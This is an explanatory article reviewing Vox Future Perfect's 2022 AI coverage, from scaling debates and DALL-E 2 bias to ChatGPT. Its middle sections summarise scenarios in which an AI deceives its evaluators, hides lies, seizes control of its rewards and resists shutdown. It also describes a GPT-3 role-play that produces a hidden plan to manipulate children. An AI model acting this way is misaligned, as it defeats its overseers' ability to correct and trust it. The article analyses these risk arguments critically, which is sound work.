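# Vox Future Perfect's AI coverage in 2022, from scaling debates to ChatGPT

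## What Future Perfect was and what it published on AI in 2022

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, an American news site that specialises in long explanatory articles. It opened on 15 October 2018 to cover what its founders considered the world's most important problems. They based their idea of importance on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Foundations and private donors have partly funded the section's work.

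Future Perfect covered artificial intelligence from its first months. In 2022, as programs that write and draw on request began to reach a wide public, three of the section's reporters, Kelsey Piper, Dylan Matthews and Sigal Samuel, wrote about how quickly the programs were improving, the prejudices they reproduced, and the possibility that their successors would escape human control. ChatGPT was released that November, the same month as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder's foundation had given the section a grant.

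### Origin and remit

In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to effective altruists, Piper traced the section to an argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, who later co-founded Vox, when both were reporting on Senate procedure for the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was important, they would write only about malaria. In 2018 the Rockefeller Foundation gave Vox money to try something less tied to the news cycle, and the two men used it to start the section. The grant was $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matthews and the policy editor Elbert Ventura led the section, and Piper and Abby Higgins joined Matthews as its first writers. On launch day, Matthews introduced it to readers with a note on its mission, *Future perfect,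 explained* (2018).

The way effective altruists choose causes helps explain Klein's joke. They compare problems by how much harm each one does, how far extra money would reduce that harm, and how few people are already working on the problem. By that reckoning, a disease that kills poor children and can be prevented with a cheap bed net ranks above almost anything that happens in a Senate committee. GiveWell, an organisation close to the movement, applies a similar test to charities and recommends the best of them. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) credited this habit of measurement with bringing rigour to a field that had seldom held its big donors to account.

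AI came onto the list through longtermism, the view that improving the far future, partly by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists hold this view. They reason that people who do not yet exist matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be vastly more of them. Even a small cut in the risk of extinction might then do more good than handing out large numbers of bed nets. People who accept this argument worry about engineered pandemics and badly designed AI before either has killed anyone. By October 2022 the longtermist strand had grown so strong that an MIT Technology Review headline described the movement as one "where the far future counts a lot more than the present".

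The section's articles reflected both ways of thinking. On its first day it published an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty, and an article on epidemics by Barack Obama's former Ebola coordinator. Over the following year its writers covered cash transfers, microfinance, factory farms and plant-based meat, as well as what Piper called existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Piper said the AI coverage included long pieces that laid out the broad case for concern and news pieces on advances in the field, written with the far future in mind. She compared Future Perfect to the sports pages because its reporters assumed that readers cared about the most important questions in the world, just as sports reporters assume that readers care about sport.

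It is harder to say how closely this tied the section to the movement. Piper told her audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, but also that "Future Perfect is not an EA project". She said Vox had deliberately kept the movement's name out of the title so that reporters would have editorial independence and the movement would not have to answer for their mistakes. If GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts with donors' money, she said, the section would report it. Yet her first evidence that the section was doing good was that people who cited Vox had given about $250,000 to GiveWell's charities in 2018. The section was open for less than three months of that year, and she acknowledged that it could not take all the credit. The comparison with a sports section fits the choice of subjects better than it fits the writers' hopes for their work, since sports editors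 do not usually count how many readers have taken up a sport.

AI was also a good subject for the section commercially. Piper reported that articles on global health and development rarely reached beyond some 10,000 loyal readers, whereas AI did "pretty well". But she passed on a worry, common among effective altruists, that publicity about AI could backfire. A popular article might leave a million people believing a simple story, in which technology companies will probably do something stupid and governments should regulate them first, when a harder one is true. In the harder story, anybody who builds very powerful AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, runs into technical problems that nobody knows how to solve, and the results may be bad even under rules that looked cautious. Piper said she hoped the section was doing more good than harm, and asked effective altruists to email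 her when they thought an article had got the balance wrong.

### The three reporters

Piper was part of the effective altruism movement before she became a journalist. According to her entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, she founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student, then led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers for technology firms, and joined Vox in September 2018. By August 2022 she had published more than 300 articles there, on subjects from deworming to prediction markets. In early February 2020, when the United States had fewer than a dozen confirmed cases of Covid-19 and many outlets were playing the virus down, she wrote that it might become a pandemic and urged an early response. Future Perfect was meant to take improbable-sounding disasters seriously before most others did, and that article is probably the best single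 piece of evidence that its method could work.

She had done the same for AI three months into the job. Piper (2018) organised *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* as nine questions for readers who knew nothing about the subject. She opened with public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI could end the human race, and said that the worry had a basis in research and that many people working in AI shared it. She then described AI's progress in playing games, generating images and translating. The more a system learns for itself from large amounts of data, the harder it becomes to predict what it will do, and it may reach its goal in a way its designers never thought of. She also introduced recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could design better AI systems, which could design better ones still.

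Two terms from that debate recur throughout the 2022 coverage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do everything a human mind can do. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, especially powerful future ones, to pursue the goals their makers intend.

The explainer pleased the people whose concerns it presented. According to the EA Forum entry, many readers praised it as rigorous and accessible, though such readers were already sympathetic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell works on alignment, announced it on 21 December 2018 under the heading *CHAI Influences Vox Article*, noting that Piper had quoted Russell and his colleague Rosie Campbell (CHAI, 2018). So at least some of the experts who vouched for the danger studied it for a living. That is normal in science reporting, and such people know the arguments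 best, but it means the explainer could not show how widely other AI researchers shared the fear.

Matthews co-founded the section and was its head writer from 2018. According to Vox's *Dylan Matthews*, he had been one of Vox's first three employees in 2014, and his main interests were global health, poverty and disputes over the right way to do philanthropy. Before the section existed, he had written for Vox about effective altruism and about donating a kidney to a stranger. AI was a side interest, and his most important contribution in 2022 was an article about effective altruism's money.

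Samuel studied philosophy at McGill University, published a novel, and was religion editor of The Atlantic before she joined Vox. There she wrote about AI, neuroscience and ethics, according to Jewish Book Council's *Sigal Samuel*. Her AI reporting in 2022 belonged mostly to what people then called AI ethics, which mainly concerned present harms of AI, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Its counterpart, AI safety, focused mainly on catastrophic risks from powerful AI, with alignment as its central problem.

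*Why it's so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased* (Samuel, 2022) illustrates the ethical questions with a hypothetical programmer building an image search engine in a world where 90 per cent of chief executives are men. A search for "CEO" can return almost only men, which is accurate but may help to keep women out of the job, or it can return a more even mix, which misrepresents the facts. Both results have some claim to be fair, and better programming cannot reconcile them.

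Of the three, only Samuel still writes for the section, which Vox was still running in March 2026. Piper left in August 2025 for The Argument, a new liberal magazine. *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025) lists Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that directs most of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving, among the magazine's investors. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and Matthews went to work there in December. Bryan Walsh, an editor on the Future Perfect team since at least 2022, followed in August 2026 (Roush, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

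### The AI articles of 2022

Three products from OpenAI, a San Francisco company, recur throughout the year's coverage. GPT-3, from 2020, is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user types a phrase or two, and it continues the text. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI unveiled in April 2022, turns a written description into a picture. ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI released by surprise on 30 November 2022, runs on an improved version of GPT-3 that the company also trained on examples of human conversation.

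Much of the excitement and the fear came from scaling, which means making an AI model more capable by giving it more parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and training it on more data with more computing power. If scaling kept working, a company with enough money could expect to build a better model without a new idea.

By August 2022 the section had a team of nine, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry. Its main articles on AI that year, and on the movement behind much of the concern about it, were these:

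- 1 January: Matthews, Piper and Samuel, *22 things we think will happen in 2022*, forecasts for the coming year.
- April: Samuel, *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images*, on DALL-E 2 and the stereotypes in its pictures.
- 19 April: Samuel, *Why it's so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased*, on notions of fairness that exclude one another.
- 15 June: Matthews, *Does this AI know it's alive?*, on the Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA, the company's language model, was sentient.
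- 8 August: Matthews, *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, on the movement's new wealth.
- August: Piper, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers. Here's why they're deeply divided*, on the split between AI ethics and AI safety.
- November: Piper, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*, the section's long feature on the risk of losing control of AI.
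- December: Piper, *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress*, which began as an edition of the section's newsletter.

Samuel wrote both articles on bias, which were published in the spring. Piper wrote the warnings about catastrophe, which came in the second half of the year. Regular readers would have seen both sets of concerns, though usually from different writers, and this division of labour looked much like the division in the field itself.

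Outside Future Perfect, Vox's video team and its technology desk, Recode, also covered AI in 2022. The Recode reporter Rebecca Heilweil wrote about ChatGPT within days of Piper. Her article, *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem* (Heilweil, 2022), focused mostly on what the technology could already do and who would have to cope with it. A professor at the Wharton business school had asked his students to try an essay question on GPT, which produced a reasonable answer that got past plagiarism software. A computer scientist at the University of North Carolina gave it his final exam, and it earned a perfect mark. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were likely to be wrong. Heilweil mentioned in passing that AI might one day threaten human safety, and she ended the article by discussing cheating and pocket calculators.

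Piper also noted the student essays and the invented facts, but to her the chatbot mattered mainly as a sign of what its makers meant to build next. When Heilweil warned that such systems can produce offensive text, she referred readers to the other desk's work, Samuel's earlier reporting on the anti-Muslim content that a previous version of GPT had generated.

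## The case that ever larger AI models could escape human control

Future Perfect's fullest statement of the danger in 2022 was Piper's November feature, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*. Piper had GPT-3 write most of the opening paragraph, and she said in the introduction that the pursuit of AGI "might kill us all".

She argues that scaling keeps making AI models more capable and that nobody has found the point where it stops working. In her view, people understand big models no better than small ones, and perhaps less well. When a model misbehaves, its makers train it to act in ways that look right to them, which may leave its underlying goals unchanged. She concludes that a very capable system whose goals differ slightly from the ones its makers intended could do enormous damage and resist attempts to correct it.

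Readers can check what Piper wrote about scaling against later events, but her claims about AI systems' goals concerned machines that nobody had yet built. For those claims she relied on Stuart Russell and on Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, two analysts at Open Philanthropy, which was a major funder of alignment research.

### How far scaling goes

These models are neural networks, programs loosely based on the brain, in which training strengthens or weakens the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one in 1958, but the method became practical only in the 2010s, when computers were up to a trillion times more powerful. Piper wrote that no one had yet discovered the limits of making such networks bigger. If GPT-2 couldn't do something, GPT-3 generally could, and if GPT-3 couldn't, then InstructGPT probably could. InstructGPT is an awkward example, because OpenAI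 had improved it by training it to give people more helpful answers, so even in 2022 size did not explain all of the progress.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had spent years collecting these models' mistakes. When he told GPT-2 that he had put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. Given a story in which someone stirs a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly he marked, and scored four and a half out of six on those the original GPT-3 had failed. The following year another blogger repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced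 flubs* that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems.

Alexander did not think this settled the matter, since a model might pass every test on the list and still lack something that people have. His stronger argument, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, was that the failures of much smaller models gave little reason to think a network of the brain's size would fail. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. For the human brain he offered 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. On those numbers, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better.

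Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, replied that he had never claimed proof. He thought the failures of such expensive systems were evidence that researchers should try something else. He pointed to BIG-bench, a huge set of tests whose 442 authors had found that some abilities improved with scale and others did not. He put the chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, while Alexander's forecasts implied 60 per cent. Both thought scaling alone would probably not be enough.

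Later in the year Marcus described three ways scaling might fail. The world might run out of training text or computing power. By one estimate, scaling up to master BIG-bench would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. Or performance on some important tasks might barely improve with size. His example was a test of implied meaning on which the best model scored 80.6 per cent. It required a model to see that "I wore gloves" means no in reply to a question about fingerprints.

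Piper's feature included none of this. Her sentence about undiscovered limits was true as written, but the feature didn't present the view that scaling would hit a limit. She quoted Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, only on whether machines would want power, though according to Marcus he also doubted that scale would be enough.

By 2024 Piper was more guarded. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* she called both camps "wildly overconfident". She had been bookmarking sceptics' claims about what language models could never do, and many had turned out to be wrong. But she was equally critical of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had extended a line on a graph from "preschooler" through successive versions of GPT to an automated AI researcher. She pointed out that Aschenbrenner had made up the scale, so nobody knew where on it a researcher belonged.

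That November the technology outlet The Information reported that gains from bigger models were shrinking. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Piper, 2024) accepted that "naive scaling" might be slowing but argued that AI's effects would grow anyway, since businesses had barely begun to use the models they already had. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recommended an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on the same question, which had become pressing because there had been no convincing leap since GPT-4. Four days later Willison gave what is probably the best short answer. He wrote that larger models were bringing smaller improvements on hard tests, but companies had found that they could also scale the computing power a model uses while it works on a question.

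Progress continued, and by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Piper was right about the direction of progress and roughly right about its speed. Her explanation, that engineers had mostly made the models bigger, fits the years before her article better than the years after.

### Looking good and being good

Piper next claimed that engineers did not understand what they were building. Programmers wrote the rules for older AI themselves, but a small change to a neural network might greatly improve its results without anyone knowing why. The dispute between Marcus and Alexander somewhat supports her. Both men typed in questions and argued about what the answers implied, and Alexander admitted that this kind of speculation was the only way to guess what abilities a network had developed. Piper also claimed that models become harder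 to interpret as they grow, but this had less support. *New AI risk intro from Vox*, an otherwise admiring post on the EA Forum, found the article she linked to on scientists' inability to explain AI unconvincing.

People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, so not understanding a machine isn't enough to make it dangerous. Piper also needed a reason to expect a model's hidden workings to be worse than its behaviour, and she found one in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which Cotra had published in July 2022.

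Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. It then learns by trial and error on a wide range of tasks, and human evaluators reward the results they like. All of these methods existed in 2022. Alex becomes good at planning and well informed about its own situation, including the fact that people with predictable blind spots grade its work.

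Suppose Alex gives business advice, and the evaluators reward it partly for how sensible the advice sounds. If they hold a false but comforting belief, Alex may earn more by flattering it than by correcting it. Magma can punish the lies it catches, but this also rewards lying well enough not to be caught, and Magma cannot tell from the scores alone whether Alex has learned to be honest or to hide its lies. Cotra called pursuing reward in this way "playing the training game". It does limited harm in the laboratory. But once many copies of Alex are running research programmes too fast for people to follow, Alex could gain more by taking control of the rewards, and stopping anyone from taking them back, than by pleasing its evaluators. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex may only learn to be more patient.

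Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: that this kind of training would be enough to produce AI that could do science by itself, that companies would race ahead without pausing, and that they would take only the most obvious precautions. She adopted the last two to make the problem clear and said she was not asserting them. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower and the work divided among many models. Piper quoted Cotra's sentence about models learning to look as desirable as possible and applied it to the quick fixes that companies were already using. She left out the assumptions, so readers could easily have mistaken a conditional argument for a forecast.

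The argument also has a gap, because rewarding a model for pleasing people might produce either a model that schemes to get the reward or one with fairly stable habits of being helpful. Cotra gave reasons to expect the schemer, but she had no such system to examine. She reported talking to researchers who thought her route to powerful AI was more likely than she did, but that the danger was much smaller.

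Piper's own experiment does little to support the case that larger models could escape human control. She asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. When she offered it a job teaching children to read, it produced a polite acceptance, followed by a bracketed plan to collect data on the pupils and learn to control people. When she asked about a cure for cancer, the bracketed text described inventing a deadlier cancer. Piper told readers that GPT-3 was not plotting anything and was playing, rather well, the part she had given it. But she wrote that the exchange did show that even a simple language model could give reassurances while producing a different line of reasoning about doing harm.

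That is fair as a statement about ability, but the bracketed thoughts were as much a performance as the polite replies and revealed nothing about the computation that produced either. Cotra's scenario also requires a model that understands its own position, and she judged that GPT-3 had little such understanding, since it could not even reliably predict text describing how OpenAI had built it.

### Slightly wrong goals

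Piper quoted Russell to explain how a mistaken goal could become a disaster. Russell wrote that if a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. According to the EA Forum post, many readers probably wouldn't understand this.

Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a farm and a river. With f units, the farm grows crops worth 10√f, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The owner values the river's r units at 10√r but forgets to include them in the objective. Here n is 2 and k is 1. The program gives all the water to the farm, so the crops are worth 100 and the river nothing. An even split would have been worth about 71 on each side, or 141 in total. Raising the farm's share from 90 to 100 adds only about 5 to the value of the crops and eliminates the river's remaining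 value of about 32, but the objective doesn't count that loss. If the owner adds a rule that the river must keep 10 units, the program will leave it exactly 10. If the program can also pump groundwater, which no rule mentions, it will pump the well dry.

So far, the owner can switch the program off. Piper left out the part of Russell's passage that addresses this, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes it. Russell argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it carry out its task. A water program that could foresee the owner switching it off, and could prevent this, would get more crops by doing so.

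This is also the usual answer to LeCun, whom Piper quoted as asking why a sentient AI would want to take over the world. "It wouldn't," he said. LeCun thinks people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to humans and which engineers need not build into machines. Russell's argument requires neither sentience nor such a drive, but it does require a system that pursues a goal in the world over time and can plan around people who might interfere. LeCun could still reply that engineers need not build such systems, or can give them limits that hold. The disagreement is then about what companies will build and how well they will control it, which Russell's mathematics cannot settle.

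In his report, Carlsmith tried to put numbers on the whole argument. He contrasted a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. He split the danger into six claims: that powerful systems that plan and act towards goals will become feasible by 2070; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; that some misaligned systems will seek power; that this will go as far as disempowering humanity; and that this outcome will be a catastrophe.

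All six claims must be true for the catastrophe to happen, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all six is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022. He called the estimate highly unstable. Piper described his conclusion as a "very real possibility" and gave neither figure. Even 5 per cent would be an appalling risk, but it might have helped her readers to know that Carlsmith, whose analysis was behind the article's most frightening passage, thought the catastrophe unlikely to happen by 2070.

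### What the researchers told AI Impacts

Piper cited a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, as evidence that the fear was widespread. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, the year before. It received 738 responses (17 per cent), some of them incomplete. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

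AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) plotted every respondent's answer side by side, showing how widely opinion was spread. Forty-eight per cent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" future at 10 per cent or more, while a quarter put it at 0. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 14 per cent.

Piper reported the 48 per cent accurately but then restated it unfairly, writing that nearly half of "the smartest people working on AI" saw at least a 1 in 10 chance that their life's work could contribute to "the annihilation of humanity". The respondents were conference authors who had answered an email, and nobody knows whether the 83 per cent who did not answer were less worried. Extinction was given as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, but the term could cover others. Piper also left out the 5 per cent median and the quarter of respondents who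 saw no risk, an omission also noted in the EA Forum post. She then relied heavily on the restated figure when she asked why, if nearly half of researchers believed this, governments had left the industry to regulate itself.

Two narrower questions, which AI Impacts put to different groups of respondents, do give her claim some support. In the first group, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In the second, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second, so chance may explain the difference, or a specific story may have seemed more plausible than a general one. Either way, the inconsistency makes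 these answers a weak basis for a precise statistic.

The respondents also took Russell's argument seriously but did not treat it as urgent. About 82 per cent called it at least a moderately important problem, but 40 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, while 27 per cent thought it more valuable. AI Impacts thanked Cotra and Carlsmith, among others, for help, discussion and encouragement, so the experts Piper cited were less independent of one another than her readers would have guessed.

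Matthews had cited the same survey in August, when he wrote that leading AI researchers put roughly even odds on AI surpassing humans at all tasks by 2059. That date is right, assuming no major disruption to science. But he added that the poll came before some of the biggest strides of the previous five years, which cannot be true of answers collected that summer, and he calculated how old he would be in 2061, the date from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. He seems to have updated an older passage and missed part of it. The wording of the question also matters. When researchers were asked in 2022 when machines could fully automate every human occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the even-odds date was 2164.

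AI Impacts' researchers repeated the survey in 2023, after ChatGPT. The forecast date for AI to perform all tasks moved earlier, to 2047, and the one for all occupations to 2116, but respondents did not become more pessimistic. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported that 38 per cent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, down from 48 per cent. On questions that named extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41 and 51 per cent gave those outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. Piper's "nearly half" therefore remained fairly accurate, but the results did not support her phrase "growing consensus".

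### ChatGPT and the forecasts

By the end of the same month, the public could try some of this for itself. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in about a week, and in *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* Piper urged her readers to try it too. She called it a funny, inventive and "totally untrustworthy" conversation partner. By default it wrote like a student with an essay due, but it improved when she asked for the style of the New Yorker. It was good at rewriting philosophers in the language of 1920s gangsters, though its imitations of Shakespeare did not scan.

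Piper's complaints were about how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave. When asked whether men are typically taller than women, it sometimes objected to generalising about people by gender. It said repeatedly that it had no opinions, but gave some in response to a clever enough prompt. Piper joked that its first law was not to embarrass OpenAI. In November she had warned about training that changes how a model presents itself but not much else about it, and this was a mild example. Piper did not claim that the behaviour was a sign of a hidden goal, and it was not one.

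Piper predicted that take-home essays would disappear and that more research would remove many of the chatbot's flaws, quite possibly soon. She was close about essays. Two years later she wrote that teachers could no longer really set them, and that unreliable detection tools had led to false accusations against many students. The flaws proved harder to remove, and in mid-2024 she was still writing about the models' tendency to make things up.

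Future Perfect also made forecasts that it could score. In January 2022 Samuel gave an 85 per cent chance that AI would discover a new drug, or a new use for an old one, promising enough for clinical trials. *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (Walsh, 2022) reported the team's verdict that she had been right. Her main example was a Covid-19 treatment from Insilico Medicine, whose chief scientist had promised to move it into trials as fast as possible. She also counted at least 23 AI-assisted treatments already in trials. The forecast was a safe one, since by her own account researchers had used AI to find several such drugs in 2020 and 2021. A company's hopes for its own molecule are also weak evidence that it deserves a trial.

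*23 things we think will happen in 2023* (Walsh, 2023) included Matthews's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4 that year. Matthews noted that the gaps between versions seemed to be getting longer, but he gave some weight to press rumours of a 2023 release. Piper had written in December that OpenAI's next major model was "just weeks or months away". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

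## DALL-E 2's bias and the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

While Piper wrote about future machines, Samuel reported that spring on DALL-E 2, which several hundred people were already using. Her April article for Vox, *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images*, opened with the kind of pictures that had made the system popular, such as a Shiba Inu in a beret and a sea otter in the style of Vermeer. It then showed what DALL-E 2 drew when asked for a lawyer or a flight attendant.

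Her subject was AI bias, meaning systematic unfairness in a model's output, often learned from its training data. Samuel took both sets of pictures from "Risks and Limitations", a document OpenAI had published alongside DALL-E 2. According to Traylor's *No quick fix*, an NBC News report from that July, OpenAI's examples included only men for the prompt "a builder" and only women for "a flight attendant". So Samuel asked why the company had released a model whose faults it had already documented.

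### How a filter removed women

Samuel gave an example of why bias is hard to remove. OpenAI had tried to filter sexual images out of the training data, partly to protect women, and found that the model then generated fewer images of women overall.

In June OpenAI explained what had happened. Its engineers had trained programs to recognise sexual and violent images and set them to remove doubtful cases, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. The engineers then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When they asked for "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

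OpenAI suspected that the internet's pictures of women were more often sexualised, and that the filters might also be biased in classifying them. It counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, that would have lowered women's share only from 50 to about 48 per cent. An average change that small can't explain why female chief executives almost disappeared. Presumably the filters affected some kinds of picture far more than others, or the model exaggerated small differences.

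To correct for this, the engineers gave some of the surviving images more weight. If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, so the engineers would count each dog twice. A similar correction to the real data shrank the gap between "woman" and "man" from eight percentage points to two, so this trade-off was easier to reduce than Samuel had suggested. But the weights could only restore the balance of the original data, which already produced too many male bosses. OpenAI said that fixing the original data was a harder problem that it was still studying.

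### Who got to use it, and why so soon

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team DALL-E 2, which means looking for a system's flaws before or during its release. One of their main recommendations was to let only trusted users try it at first, and OpenAI agreed. In April about 400 employees, board members, academics and artists had access, and none of them could use it commercially. Samuel gave the company credit for this. OpenAI had been less strict with GPT-3, letting selected businesses use it commercially while scholars were still studying its anti-Muslim bias. But OpenAI soon widened access to DALL-E 2. According to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 more people a week.

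Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Samuel that a limited release was useful because nobody could predict everything that would go wrong. "It's valuable to get in contact with reality," he said. Samuel answered that developers already knew about many of the recurring problems, so discovering them was a weak reason to release the model. She reported that some experts thought companies should stop building and releasing new systems until ethics research had caught up.

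Later events partly supported both sides. In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 drew people. It said early users had flagged biased images, which it used to design and evaluate the change. But the company had already described the bias in April, so the users were helping it test a fix for a problem it knew about.

Brundage also said that some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to get DALL-E 2 out because they could see that others were catching up. Samuel built the rest of her argument on this remark. She argued that a company that comes first wins prestige and customers, and one that waits to fix its model may get neither, so each has a reason to release a flawed model even if all of them would prefer to be careful. OpenAI had admitted in its risk document that merely showing DALL-E 2 could lead others to invest more in similar technology.

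For remedies, Samuel turned to a paper from Anthropic, then a young AI safety company. Its researchers wanted governments to pay for computing power for academics, who had less reason to rush out a product. The largest experiments needed more than 300,000 times as much computing power as a decade earlier, which few universities could afford. The researchers also wanted voluntary standards that could later become law. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Samuel that the field had no agreed ways of measuring bias.

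By the end of the year, Google, Meta and Stability AI had all presented their own image or video generators. This fits Samuel's account of the race, but it doesn't show that DALL-E 2 sped them up, since according to Brundage, rivals were already close behind in April.

### The July fix and the forecast

OpenAI's change applied to requests that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said that in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not publish the underlying figures. Since the share after the change cannot exceed 100 per cent, at most about 8 per cent of users can have said this before it. If the earlier share was 2 per cent, it would have risen to only 24 per cent.

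OpenAI also did not say how the technique worked, but users soon guessed. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". Another of his unfinished prompts produced a sign reading "FEMALE". OpenAI then confirmed that it was adding a race and a gender to vague prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

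OpenAI had changed users' prompts without changing the model. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, found that the updated system followed his prompts less accurately. He told NBC News that only retraining would fix the problem. Sandra Wachter of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that made the model seem less biased while society stayed the same. That is true, but changing society is a lot to expect of an image generator, and a change that stops it from drawing only male builders is worth having.

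The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Somebody has to choose what a chief executive should look like, as in Samuel's imaginary image search. OpenAI's choice to reflect the world's population rather than the actual workforce is defensible, but its users learned of it from stray words on signs in the generated images.

In the list of predictions that Walsh introduced at the start of 2023, Samuel gave a 90 per cent chance that an AI company would knowingly release a biased image or video model that year. The release would count as knowing if the company admitted the bias in its own documentation or trained the model on data notorious for bias. Experts or journalists with access to the product would judge whether it was biased.

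OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that by default the model tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. The company had also relaxed its broad filter on sexual images so that it would remove fewer pictures of women from the training data. Rewriting users' requests did not reliably correct this bias. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, examined pictures produced from the request "a group of rich people", which the software had expanded into a long description of a "diverse group" outside a mansion. Only some of the pictures were fairly diverse.

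The forecast was about as safe as Samuel's earlier one on AI-designed drugs. Critics had already found bias in the leading image models of 2022, and no law stopped companies from releasing more of them. Oddly, a company that described its model's faults honestly was more likely to fail her test than one that kept quiet.

### Piper's two camps

In August 2022 Piper wrote about AI ethics researchers, who worked on problems like these, and alignment researchers, who worked on the dangers she feared most. As an example of what the ethics researchers studied, she described a program that offers a woman less credit than a man with the same qualifications. She said alignment researchers feared that people's ways of supervising AI would stop working as it became more powerful.

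Ethics researchers thought the alignment camp was neglecting harms that people already suffered in favour of harms that might never happen. Many alignment researchers thought ethics work at the big AI companies was mostly public relations and would not change the industry's direction.

Piper thought the fight was unnecessary. In some ways, she wrote, alignment was the bias problem on a much larger scale, because in both cases people were giving power to systems they did not fully understand and could not always check. Climate researchers who study present warming do not usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects, and she thought AI researchers could behave the same way. She guessed that the hostility came from scarcity. The public understood little about AI, so each camp felt that attention to the other's concerns took attention away from its own.

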